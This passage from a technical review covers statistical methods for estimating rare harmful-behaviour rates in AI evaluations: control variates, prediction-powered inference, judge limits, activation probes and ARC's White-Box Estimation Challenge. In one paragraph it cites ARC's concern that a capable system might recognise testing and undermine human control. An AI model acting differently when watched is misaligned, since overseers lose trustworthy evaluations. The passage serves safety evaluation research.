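For plain sampling, the same product of compute and variance (in units of Var(Y)) is 1, so the expression is the variance ratio at equal compute. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger prove the general version for any number of surrogates in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*. Multifidelity Monte Carlo combines a few runs of a model that needs a lot of compute with many runs of models that need less. They developed it for engineering simulations, but the mathematics requires only the correlations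 and the compute per run.

As an example, take ρ² = 0.5 and a score that costs 1% of a label. The best split scores ten runs for every one it labels. A budget worth 1,000 labels then buys 909 labels and 9,091 scores, and the variance falls to 60.5% of what 1,000 plain labels would give. Other combinations look like this:

| ρ² | Ratio if a score costs 0.1% of a label | 1% | 10% | Highest score cost that still helps |
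|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 17% |
| 0.074 | 0.943 | 0.979 | 1.10 | 1.9% |
| 0.008 | 0.998 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.2% |

A ratio above 1 means that the evaluator would do better to ignore the score and spend everything on labels. The last column comes from setting the ratio equal to 1 and solving for w:

$$w < \frac{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{1+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

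When ρ² is small, the right-hand side is about ρ²/4. The flag in the running example therefore helps only if it uses less than about 1.9% of the resources a label needs. At p = 0.00001, where the flag's ρ² is 0.008, it must use less than 0.2%.

If the evaluator has to generate the runs, every scored run also costs a run of the model, but so does every labelled run in a plain count. Assuming the score itself is free to read, generating extra runs only to score them saves money only if ρ² is larger than the run's share of the combined cost of a run and its label. With ρ² = 0.074, a run has to cost less than about 8% as much as a label. For an agentic task that costs one dollar to run and two dollars to label, the run's share is one third, so ρ² has to be above 0.33. With a weaker signal, the evaluator gets a better estimate for the same money by labelling every run they generate.

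An evaluator may have several signals at different prices. Peherstorfer and colleagues arrange them in a nested design, in which the most expensive source sees the fewest runs and each cheaper one sees the same runs plus more. Suppose human labels are the standard, a judge model costs 5% as much and has ρ² = 0.5, and a probe costs 0.01% as much and has ρ² = 0.3. With subscripts J for the judge and P for the probe, the variance ratio is

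$$\left(\sqrt{1-\rho_J^2} + \sqrt{w_J(\rho_J^2-\rho_P^2)} + \sqrt{w_P\,\rho_P^2}\right)^2$$

The judge alone gives 0.75 and the probe alone gives 0.71, so the probe is better value even though it is less accurate. Using both gives 0.66. In the best design, the judge scores 2.8 runs and the probe scores 77 for each run that a human labels.

Adding a signal can also make the design worse. If the judge's ρ² were only 0.32, the three-level design would give 0.74, and the evaluator should drop the judge and keep the probe. Peherstorfer and colleagues stress that a surrogate's value depends on what the other surrogates already contribute. They recommend trying every subset, which is feasible with fewer than about ten surrogates.

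Their method is harder to use when failures are rare, because the best split depends on correlations that they estimate from a small pilot sample. In one of their examples, 100 runs of each model were enough, because small errors in the correlations barely change the split. But at p = 0.0001, a pilot of 100 runs has a 99% chance of containing no failures, in which case it gives no estimate of ρ. The evaluator then has to calculate ρ² from a recall and a false-positive rate measured elsewhere, plus a guess at p. Chen and colleagues provide planning software that accepts such inputs.

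### Prediction-powered inference

Much of the recent work on this problem goes under another name. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, consider a scientist who has a few trusted measurements and a machine-learning system that can predict many more. To estimate an average, the scientist averages the predictions f over N unlabelled cases and subtracts the average prediction error on n labelled ones:

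$$\hat p = \mathrm{mean}_N(f) - \mathrm{mean}_n(f - Y)$$

Rearranging the terms turns this into a control variate with an estimated mean and a coefficient of exactly 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. Their framework extends it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and gives valid confidence intervals however poor the predictions are.

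"Prediction-Powered Inference" tested its method on real datasets by hiding most of the labels. Showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 449 human-annotated images with the plain method and 189 when predictions from a computer-vision model were added. Detecting deforestation in the Amazon took 35 labels without predictions and 21 with them. Treating the predictions as measurements gave narrow intervals that missed the true value in every application.

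Fixing the coefficient at 1 is harmless if f is a calibrated score, because 1 is then the ideal value. It can be very harmful if f is a yes/no flag. When N is much larger than n, the estimate improves on plain sampling only if

$$\mathrm{Var}(f - Y) < \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

Suppose the flag is wrong with the same probability e on failures and on harmless runs. The difference f − Y is then 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed failure and 0 otherwise, and the condition becomes

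$$e - (1-2p)^2e^2 < p(1-p)$$

At p = 0.5, the flag helps as long as it is wrong less than 25% of the time. At p = 0.1, the limit is about 9.6%, and for small p it is almost exactly p. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, the flag helps only if it is wrong less often than that.

The flag in the running example is wrong about ten times as often as the harmful behaviour occurs, mostly through false alarms. With a coefficient of 1, the estimate's variance is ten times that of plain sampling, so the evaluator would need about ten million labels to match the precision of one million without the flag. An evaluator who combines an off-the-shelf formula with an off-the-shelf classifier can therefore do far worse than one who uses neither. With the ideal coefficient of 0.083, the same flag reduces variance by 7.4%.

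A later version of the method, PPI++, solves this by tuning the coefficient. Its ideal value is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The extra factor 1 + n/N appears only because N excludes the labelled runs here, whereas the nested design includes them. Once we account for this, the two estimators are identical.

Chen and colleagues used the variance of PPI++ to derive formulas for how many labels a study needs to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability. When unlabelled cases are plentiful, the study needs about 1 − R² times the usual number, where R² is the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. They also explain that if PPI++ makes the best use of the prediction, no other estimator that uses only the prediction can do better in large samples. A tuned coefficient is enough to achieve this for a yes/no flag, but a continuous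 score may first need converting into a calibrated one.

The rule of thumb was close for one of their real datasets but overestimated the reduction in labels for another. For average blood pressure in a US health survey, a model that used age, sex, race and body measurements had an R² of 0.26 and reduced the number of labels from 187 to 142, or by 24%. For the proportions of two types of pancreatic cell, a model that used a single gene had an R² of 0.97. The rule predicts a 97% reduction, but the number of labels fell only from 785 to 325, or by 59%, because there were just 500 unlabelled cells.

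Even a tuned coefficient can waste a useful signal. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, report that the gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice, and they attribute this to predictions that are good for some cases and misleading for others. In their simplest example, the outcome rises steadily with an input, while the prediction is U-shaped. The prediction moves with the outcome on one side and against it on the other, so the overall correlation and the ideal coefficient are both zero. Keeping the prediction only where the input is above average, and replacing it with zero elsewhere, removes up to 16% of the variance.

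A probe might similarly track failures on coding tasks but react to harmless vocabulary in medical questions. An evaluator can set its score to zero on the medical questions, and the estimate stays unbiased if they do this for both labelled and unlabelled runs. The ceiling for calibrated scores still applies, because the filtered score is a crude approximation to the calibrated score based on both the probe's output and the conversation's topic.

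### Judges and reward models

The most direct test of control variates on language models is *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025). Their method, Control Variates Evaluation, estimates win rates, meaning how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. The label is a person's verdict on a pair of answers, scored 1, 0, or 0.5 for a tie. The signal is a cheaper model's verdict on the same pair.

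Zhou and colleagues take three of their four signals from reward models, which score how good an answer is. A logistic function converts the difference between two answers' scores into a predicted probability that the first answer wins. The fourth signal is a verdict from GPT-4. The team also fine-tuned two of the reward models on past human votes, always leaving out votes on the model under evaluation.

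The human votes came from two public datasets, Chatbot Arena (about 33,000 votes on 20 models) and MT Bench (about 3,400 votes on six). The table shows the share of labels saved, ρ², averaged over pairs of models with at least 100 votes. In the last two columns, GPT-4 replaces the human as the expensive labeller.

| Signal | Human labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Human labels saved, MT Bench | GPT-4 labels saved, Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 labels saved, MT Bench |
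|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% | 22.8% | 14.6% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% | 13.5% | 15.1% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% | – | – |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% | – | – |

A reward model with 2 billion parameters saved over 20% of GPT-4 labels on Chatbot Arena and nearly 15% on MT Bench, but only about half those shares of human labels. Fine-tuning made more difference than model size. On Chatbot Arena, it roughly tripled the saving from Skywork-8B, making it twice the saving from GPT-4.

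The savings also matched the predictions. Zhou and colleagues repeated each evaluation 1,000 times on resampled data and measured the actual error. When they reduced the label counts on the plain human evaluation's error curve by the predicted saving, the curve matched the one for the corrected estimates. An evaluator can therefore compute ρ² on a small labelled sample and estimate roughly how many labels the method will save. Without the correction, GPT-4's verdicts alone had a large error that collecting more verdicts would not remove.

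These results are for win rates, and wins are common. The savings might be much smaller for rare failures. For example, a yes/no judge with ρ² = 0.122 at p = 0.5 and equal false positive and false negative rates would agree with people about 67% of the time. If it kept those error rates for a failure with p = 0.001, its ρ² would be 0.0006, and the saving would fall from 12% to 0.06%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds a similar pattern for another estimator, which corrects a judge's verdicts using the judge's measured error rates. That estimator's advantage over human labels alone is greatest when the true rate is near one half.

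Judges have improved since GPT-4, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit that depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates. Let b be the share of the evaluated model's outputs that are correct or safe. If the judge agrees with the true label at least half of the time, but at a rate no higher than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

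They also prove that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the control variate with its ideal coefficient, provided that the labelled runs are a random sample, the judge's verdicts are yes or no, and the estimator treats those verdicts as a black box.

In a safety test, b is 1 − p, so the theorem covers every judge that is wrong at least as often as the model fails. If the model fails once in 10,000 runs, even a judge that is right 99.98% of the time counts as "no better than the model", and the limit applies to it.

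The limit follows from precision and recall. The judge's mistakes are the failures it misses plus its false alarms, and the model's failures are those the judge misses plus those it catches. If there are at least as many mistakes as failures, there must be at least as many false alarms as caught failures, so precision is at most 50%. When a flag's recall is above its false-positive rate, ρ² is at most precision times recall. So ρ² cannot exceed one half here, and it can get close only if the judge catches nearly every failure.

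Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that make ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, with ε below 1. Such a judge can reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most 2/ε. For yes/no judges, the precision argument gives a tighter limit of 1 + 1/ε. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could therefore reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most 11. If the model fails on one run in 10,000 (p = 0.0001), this judge could be wrong on only one run in 100,000.

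They prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities. Their condition, restated for a calibrated score, is that the average score over failures is at most one half. We already know that this average is almost exactly the fraction of variance removed when failures are rare, so the theorem follows in this case.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. On MMLU, the judge's answers replaced the answer key. The best possible saving stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 judging on MT-Bench, the best possible saving came close to two for some models but never reached it.

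When Llama 3.1 405B judged answers on MMLU, using the next-token probability it assigned to the evaluated model's answer consistently gave a larger saving than using the judge's chosen answer. The saving factor rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which is about five percentage points less accurate, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

However, Dorner and colleagues show that at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, a judge can have the correct average and still be useless for reducing variance. Such judges are easy to construct when failures are rare. For example, if p = 0.0001, a judge that flags one run in 10,000 at random has the right flag rate and agrees with the true label on 99.98% of runs, but its correlation with failure is zero.

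The limit has an exception when judging is much easier than the task. For example, recognising instructions for making a nerve agent may be easier than answering a hard chemistry question. But the judge must still have an error rate below the model's failure rate, which gets harder as the model becomes safer. The theorem also assumes that the labelled runs are a uniform random sample, so it does not apply when the judge is used to choose which runs to label.

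### Activation probes

A probe needs less than a millionth of the computation of a judge with 8 billion parameters. If the activations are a by-product of the run and such a judge supplies the labels, the probe breaks even on computation at a ρ² of about one in a million. Whether it saves a noticeable amount depends on its accuracy.

A probe's recall at a fixed false-positive rate is enough to calculate ρ² for any failure rate. None of the experiments with judges and reward models used a probe on a language model's activations, and none of them estimated a rare rate of harmful behaviour. The following figures are therefore calculations for hypothetical probes, with a known control mean and the ideal coefficient:

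| Recall | False-positive rate | Variance ratio at p = 0.001 | Variance ratio at p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.918 | 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.574 | 0.992 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.584 | 0.976 |
| 50% | 0.001% | 0.510 | 0.833 |

The probe in the top row saves 8% of the labels when one run in a thousand fails, but only about 0.1% when one in a hundred thousand does, although it would look excellent in most reports. At the lower failure rate, the probe that misses half of the failures but raises only one false alarm in 100,000 harmless runs removes almost 190 times as much variance as the first. The evaluator can often move a probe from one row towards another by changing its threshold.

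Reports that give recall only at a 1% false-positive rate omit the much lower false-positive rates that matter here. Measuring recall at those rates takes a lot of data, because a million harmless runs would produce only about ten false alarms at a rate of 0.001%. Most of these runs don't need labels, though. When failures are very rare, nearly every run is harmless, so the share of all runs that the probe flags is, to within a negligible amount, an upper limit on its false-positive rate.

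The same count gives a quick test before any labelling. ρ² is at most precision times recall, and precision is p times recall divided by the flagged share s, so ρ² is at most p/s. If a probe flags 1% of traffic and the evaluator believes p is about 0.00001, the flag can remove at most 0.1% of the variance, even if it catches every failure.

The closest thing to a field test comes from medicine. Chen and colleagues planned a study of how common melanoma is in a collection of 33,126 skin images, 1.8% of which show the disease. One of their predictors was a logistic regression on the embeddings of CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. This is much like a probe, but it reads the network's final output instead of its intermediate activations. There were also two simpler predictors, one using patient information and the other a compressed version of the image.

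| Predictor | Area under the ROC curve | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,334 |
| Patient information | 0.72 | 1,299 |
| Compressed image | 0.79 | 1,310 |
| CLIP embeddings | 0.83 | 1,296 |

With 10,000 unlabelled images to estimate the control mean, the CLIP predictor saved 38 labels, or about 3%. That was only three more than the patient information saved, although the CLIP predictor was much better at telling melanomas from harmless moles. The compressed image also ranked cases better than the patient information, but it saved fewer labels. The squared correlation was below 0.05 for all three. Melanoma in this collection is 180 times as common as a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

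## Hidden activations with a computed mean

Finding a probe's control mean usually requires scoring many runs. But anyone who has a neural network's weights and a formula for the distribution of its inputs can sometimes calculate a hidden layer's average activation, at least approximately, without running the network. The most direct test of this idea is a 2026 contest held by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd. Contestants estimated the average outputs of neural networks, and several used activations from a middle layer as control variates.

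### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives a safety reason for the contest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to find out whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in unusual situations. Running the system on many test inputs may not settle this, because it may recognise that it is being tested, so ARC is looking for methods that work from the weights. ARC conjectures more broadly that a calculation from the weights can always do at least as well as random sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. For now, ARC studies networks with random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares them to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive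 step to be much more difficult.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) describes the main task, which follows a warm-up round and uses networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each. The input is a list of 256 independent numbers from the standard normal distribution. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of random weights and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A contestant's program receives the weights of one network and estimates the average of each of the 256 final activations over all possible inputs. The organisers compare these estimates with reference averages from a very large number of runs.

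The program may use 2.72 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per network. One run takes about 4.2 million (two operations for each of 256 × 256 weights in 32 layers), so the budget allows about 65,000 plain runs. AIcrowd's *problem setup* defines the score as the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with shares below 10% counted as 10%. Above that floor, doubling the number of plain runs halves the error and doubles the compute, which leaves the score unchanged. The score therefore measures the same thing as the variance ratio at equal compute.

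In control-variate notation, Y is now a final activation instead of a yes/no failure, and the signal S is a hidden layer's activation on the same run. No label is needed because each run produces Y directly.

### Computing a layer's mean from the weights

The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time. In the first layer, each neuron's input z is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so z is itself normal, with mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the length ‖w‖ of the neuron's weight vector. The average of ReLU(z) is then exactly

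$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

With the contest's random weights, ‖w‖ is about 1.41, so a typical first-layer neuron has an average activation of about 0.56.

For a normal z with any mean m and standard deviation s, the average is

$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = m\,\Phi(m/s) + s\,\varphi(m/s)$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below the given point. If m = 0.5 and s = 1, this gives 0.698.

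Using the formula in later layers requires m and s for every neuron. Multiplying by the weight matrix W changes the previous layer's mean vector μ to exactly Wμ and its covariance matrix Σ to exactly WΣWᵀ. The ReLU introduces the approximation because its outputs are not normal. The next layer's inputs are sums of 256 such outputs and are only roughly normal, but moment propagation treats them as normal and repeats the same steps at every layer.

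Cumulants describe how far a distribution is from normal. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures lopsidedness and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are, and both are zero for a normal distribution. If κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of z, a better approximation to the average adds two terms to the normal formula:

$$-\frac{\kappa_3}{6}\,\frac{m\,\varphi(m/s)}{s^3} + \frac{\kappa_4}{24}\left(\frac{m^2}{s^2}-1\right)\frac{\varphi(m/s)}{s^3}$$

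In the example with m = 0.5 and s = 1, a third cumulant of 0.3 lowers the average from 0.698 to 0.689.

Cumulant propagation also carries these higher cumulants through the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues develop the method for random networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They write the ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are suited to the normal distribution. For jointly normal inputs, the covariance of two neurons' activations is then a power series in the covariance of their inputs. The input covariance between different neurons in a layer of width n is typically of order 1/√n, or about 1/16 at width 256, so the terms shrink quickly and a few are enough. A neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues treat repeated neurons separately.

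They prove that, for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε², as long as ε² is at most of order 1/n². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Their experiments used ReLU activations. In networks 256 wide with four hidden layers, the method beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

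Depth is the weak point. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers and cumulants up to order K, the squared error relative to the output's variance is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

Going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width multiplies this bound by 512 when K = 3. Contest measurements show a similar deterioration. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) collects results from contestants' write-ups. One contestant, hyojun_kwon, found that ARC's third-order method was 46 times better than sampling at depth 4 but only 1.3 times better, and unstable, at depth 32. hyojun_kwon explains that errors build up because each layer passes on the existing error in the mean at about its original size and adds a new one.

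Raising K further is impractical because a full set of fourth-order cumulants for 256 neurons has more than four billion entries. Carrying only means and covariances takes far less compute, about as much as 512 runs, or 0.8% of a contestant's budget of 65,000 runs. But jamesrahenry found such a calculation about as accurate as plain sampling with equal compute at width 256 and depth 32, so it only matches the accuracy of about 512 runs.

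### Correcting the output with a hidden layer

A computed mean that is too inaccurate to use as the estimate can still help correct a sampled estimate. Liston's *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers* describes a contest entry that used one this way. Liston first computed the mean through all 32 layers, then replaced that calculation with the average of 6,144 sampled runs, which cut the squared error from about 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.74 × 10⁻⁶. Liston later reused the computed mean as the control mean for a hidden layer.

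The estimator runs the network on a batch of random inputs and averages the activations at a chosen layer k and at the output. It subtracts the computed mean for layer k from the sampled mean, then carries the difference forward to the output. At each remaining layer, it multiplies the difference by the weights, then multiplies each neuron's value by the share of sampled inputs on which that neuron was active (a ReLU has slope 1 when active and 0 otherwise). Finally, it subtracts a fraction β of the result from the sampled mean of the output.

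Suppose a neuron at layer k has a true mean of 0.50, a sampled mean of 0.52 and a computed mean of 0.49. The estimator uses the difference between the sampled and computed means, which is 0.03. Of this, 0.02 is sampling error, which probably shifted the output as well and is worth removing. The remaining 0.01 is error in the computed mean, and subtracting it makes the estimate less accurate.

To find the best β, consider a single output. Let e be its sampling error, let t be the sampling error at layer k after the estimator has carried it to the output, and let d be the error of the computed mean, carried forward in the same way. The corrected output is then off by

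$$e - \beta t + \beta d$$

Over repeated batches, e and t average zero, while d stays the same because it depends only on the weights (we treat the carrying step as fixed too). The mean squared error is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) - 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(e,t) + \beta^2\left(\mathrm{Var}(t) + d^2\right)$$

This is the usual parabola with one extra term, d². Its lowest point is at

$$\beta^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + d^2}$$

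If the computed mean is exact, d = 0 and β\* is the ordinary control variate coefficient. Otherwise the best fraction is smaller. Substituting it back, with ρ for the correlation of e and t, gives an error relative to plain sampling of

$$1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1 + d^2/\mathrm{Var}(t)}$$

When the squared bias equals the variance of the carried sampling error, the control removes half as much as it would with an exact mean. The same formulas hold for several outputs if each term is averaged over the outputs.

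An inexact control mean also becomes a bigger problem as the sample grows. Doubling the number of runs halves Var(t) but does not change d², so d²/Var(t) doubles. Liston's tests on 20 networks show this for a control at layer 22. With 30,000 runs, the best tested fraction was 0.1, and the control reduced the squared error by 8%. With 60,000 runs, the best tested fraction was zero.

Scoring more runs makes an estimated control mean more accurate, but a computed mean improves only with a better calculation. This changes the best use of a budget. Let F be the fixed compute for the control mean, c the compute per run, v the variance per run after the correction, and b the remaining bias. With N runs, the product of error and compute is

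$$\left(\frac{v}{N} + b^2\right)(F + cN) = vc + b^2F + \frac{vF}{N} + b^2cN$$

As with the split between scores and labels, the best choice makes the last two terms equal:

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{vF}{b^2c}}$$

Doing fewer runs than this puts too much of the compute into the fixed calculation, while additional runs use compute to reduce sampling noise that is already small compared with the bias.

### How deep to place the control

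A control closer to the output should predict the output error better, because less of the network lies between them. But the computed mean becomes less accurate with every layer. To separate these effects, Liston tested three control layers on 30 networks, once with the computed mean and once with a near-exact mean that the contest entry could not use. The table shows how much of the squared error each control removed and what fraction of a full run is needed to reach its layer.

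| Control layer | Share of a full run | Error removed, near-exact mean | Error removed, computed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 41% | 18.8% | 7.4% |
| 18 | 56% | 29.5% | 4.3% |
| 24 | 75% | 45.2% | 1.7% |

Later controls give larger reductions with the near-exact mean but smaller ones with the computed mean. At layer 24, using the computed mean almost eliminates a 45% reduction. If Liston used close to the best fraction in every case, the formula implies that d² was about 1.5 times Var(t) at layer 13, 6 times at layer 18 and 26 times at layer 24. The hidden activations contained plenty of information about the output error, but the computed mean was too inaccurate for the estimator to use it.

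A contestant could instead sample the control mean by running extra inputs through only the first k layers. As with any signal that requires extra runs, this helps only if ρ² exceeds the fraction of a full run's compute needed to read the signal. At all three layers, the error reduction with a near-exact mean is smaller than that fraction. At layer 24, for example, each extra partial run would use 75% of the compute of a full run, for a control that removes 45% of the error. Another contestant, kaileh57, tried to save compute by sharing the early layers in this way and also concluded that correlation builds up more slowly than compute.

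Other contestants' results cover a wider range of depths. *A technique census of Phase 1* lists a control at layer 1 with an exact mean, which made the estimate slightly worse (a factor of 0.93). The first layer's mean is easy to calculate, but after 31 more layers, that layer's sampling error has little connection to the error at the output. At layer 6, hyojun_kwon used a computed mean and obtained a 2.39-fold improvement on networks not used for tuning. The same contestant calculated that a perfect mean at the next-to-last layer would give a 110-fold improvement by removing 99% of the variance, but no one has a way to compute that mean accurately enough.

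The layer-6 result looks far better than Liston's results at layer 13, even with a near-exact mean. Different baselines may explain part of the gap. Liston's "no control" estimate already used inputs in pairs, x and −x, and adjusted the batch so that its covariances matched the true ones, which removes some of the noise that a control variate would otherwise remove. With paired inputs, any linear function of the input averages exactly zero in every batch, so it has no sampling error to correct.

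Contestants repeatedly found that controls helped less with better sampling designs. For example, qi_zhang5's linear control gave a 1.42-fold improvement with independent random inputs, but only 1.04-fold with Sobol points, which spread the inputs more evenly. Another contestant, kaileh57, proved that a large class of controls has no effect with one widely used set of 66,048 inputs. In every such sample, any polynomial of the input in that class, up to degree five, has a sample average exactly equal to its true mean. The theorem doesn't cover controls that read hidden activations.

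A team led by the contestant Cipo got a hidden-layer control to work on top of that design. They calculated the mean at layer 9 using a formula with 90 coefficients fitted on other networks, estimated how an error at layer 9 affects the output, and subtracted 75% of the predicted error. jamesrahenry reports that this cut the final squared error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 26.3%) and improved the estimates for 34 of the 50 networks. This is probably the best measure of what a hidden-layer control adds when the sampling is already good.

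### Learning the error of the computed mean

Since the computed mean was the main limitation, Liston trained a small neural network to correct it. Liston ran 320,000 inputs through each of thousands of random networks to get nearly exact averages at the hidden layers, and the small network learned to predict the difference between these and the computed averages. The final entry used the corrected mean at layer 22 and subtracted 60% of the carried difference.

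In the tests on 20 networks, the correction lowered the squared error by 17% with 30,000 runs and by 19% with 60,000, compared with the best result from the uncorrected mean. It also made the control useful again at 60,000 runs, where the best tested fraction without the correction had been zero.

Some of the error is so regular that a much simpler correction helps. The contestant pscamillo found that multiplying the computed final means by a single constant, 0.9921, cut their squared error to about a third. With this correction, a calculation using means and covariances was as accurate as full third-order propagation and took about a five-hundredth of the compute. Three contestants have found nearly the same constant, but none has derived it from theory.

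Liston's model had a flaw, however, because five of its 16 inputs for each neuron came from the same batch of runs that the control was meant to correct. These inputs compared the variances and higher cumulants in the sample with the computed ones. Liston had deliberately left out the sampled mean. Given a sampled mean of 0.52 and a computed mean of 0.49, the model might learn to move the computed mean towards the sampled one. That would remove the difference between them, which the control needs to measure sampling error.

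Some of this happened anyway, because a batch with an unusual mean tends to have unusual variances too. Liston later ran 48 networks on eight independent batches each and looked at how the learned correction changed from batch to batch. Liston carried these changes through to the output, where they had a correlation of 0.885 with the sampling error of the layer-22 mean. The difference at layer 22 explained 66.9% of the variance of the output noise before the correction and 42.5% after it.

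The fall in explained variance suggests that the learned correction cancelled some parts of the sampling error more than others. Cancelling the same fraction in every neuron would have done less harm, because a larger β could have compensated for it. When Liston replaced each batch's correction with the average over batches, the squared error fell by a further 22.6%. The entry could not use this average because computing it requires several batches for the same network. An evaluator can avoid the problem by computing the correction from runs outside the batch, as in cross-fitting.

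A better control mean must also reduce the error enough to justify its compute. When Liston replaced an earlier control with the one at layer 22, the squared error fell by 22.5%, but the share of the budget rose from 10.0% to 12.7%, so the score improved by only 1.3%. In an earlier version with a control at layer 8, a more faithful calculation of the mean reduced the error by 29.5% but made the score 16.6% worse.

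### The contest results and what they imply for rare failures

ARC said before the contest that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. Phase 1 did not produce such an algorithm. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. This fits the contestants' accounts that the calculations work better as corrections to sampling estimates than as estimates on their own.

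Hidden-layer controls were one of several ways to improve on plain sampling. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a fixed set of evenly spread inputs and faster matrix multiplication, and scored 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference. Liston's complete entry scored about 4.8 times better than that reference. Cipo's team combined a fixed set of evenly spread inputs with their layer-9 control and scored about 7 times better.

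These scores come from 50 public networks, which may have been unusually easy. The contestant keenanpepper drew 20,000 random sets from the full collection of public networks, and only 0.19% of them had an average error as low as that of the leaderboard set. The organisers' ranking depends on a private re-evaluation, which was still in progress when Phase 2 opened, and none of the contestants' figures come from it.

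For Phase 2, whose submissions closed on 17 October 2026, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant propagation a better chance. This lowers the ratio L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where Wu and colleagues clearly beat sampling. If their conjecture is right, the bound on the relative error is 64 times lower than in Phase 1 for second-order propagation and 512 times lower for third-order. A more accurate computed mean would also allow a control closer to the output. AIcrowd still expected depth to remain a challenge at 16 layers.

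Evaluators can't yet use this method on language models, because the calculation relies on conditions that real models don't meet. The contest's inputs follow a normal distribution, so the first layer's mean can be computed exactly, but no formula describes the distribution of users' prompts. The contest networks' weights are also random and independent, which keeps the covariances between different neurons small. Training makes weights depend on one another, and ARC describes accurate estimation from the weights of trained networks as challenging even for tiny models.

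The contest also concerns average activations, which every run helps to estimate. qi_zhang5 estimated from the public networks that a single run has a variance of about 0.0405. Matching Liston's squared error of 1.218 × 10⁻⁶ would therefore take about 33,000 plain runs, whereas Liston used the compute of about 7,100. With the same compute and the same reduction, an estimate for a failure with p = 0.0001 would still have a relative standard error of about 55%, because 33,000 plain runs would contain only about three failures. The reduction would probably be smaller, because the ceiling on variance reduction for rare failures applies to hidden activations as to any other signal.

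Bias matters more when estimating a rare failure rate than when estimating an average activation. A shift of 0.00005 from an inexact control mean hardly matters for an activation that averages 0.5, but it is half of a failure rate of 0.0001. Repeating the test with new runs would not reveal the shift, because the same computed mean would move every estimate by the same amount.

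## Next-token probabilities and predictions from partial outputs

Nobody can yet compute a language model's average activations from its weights, but the model computes the probabilities of the next token exactly at every step of a run. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, use these probabilities to build a control variate whose mean is exactly zero, so the evaluator does not need to estimate that mean.

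### A correction with mean zero

The method starts with a potential, a function ψ that assigns a number to every partial output. A natural choice is a guess at the probability that a run beginning this way will end in a failure, but any function will do. When the text is complete, ψ takes the value Y. Write $x_0$ for the prompt alone and $x_t$ for the text after t tokens, counting the marker that ends the text as a token. The changes in ψ along a run then add up to the outcome, because everything in between cancels:

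$$Y = \psi(x_0) + \sum_t \bigl[\psi(x_t) - \psi(x_{t-1})\bigr]$$

Before the software samples token t, the model has already computed the probability of every candidate a. The evaluator can therefore work out the average value that the potential will have after that token:

$$\bar\psi(x_{t-1}) = \sum_a P(a \mid x_{t-1})\,\psi(x_{t-1}a)$$

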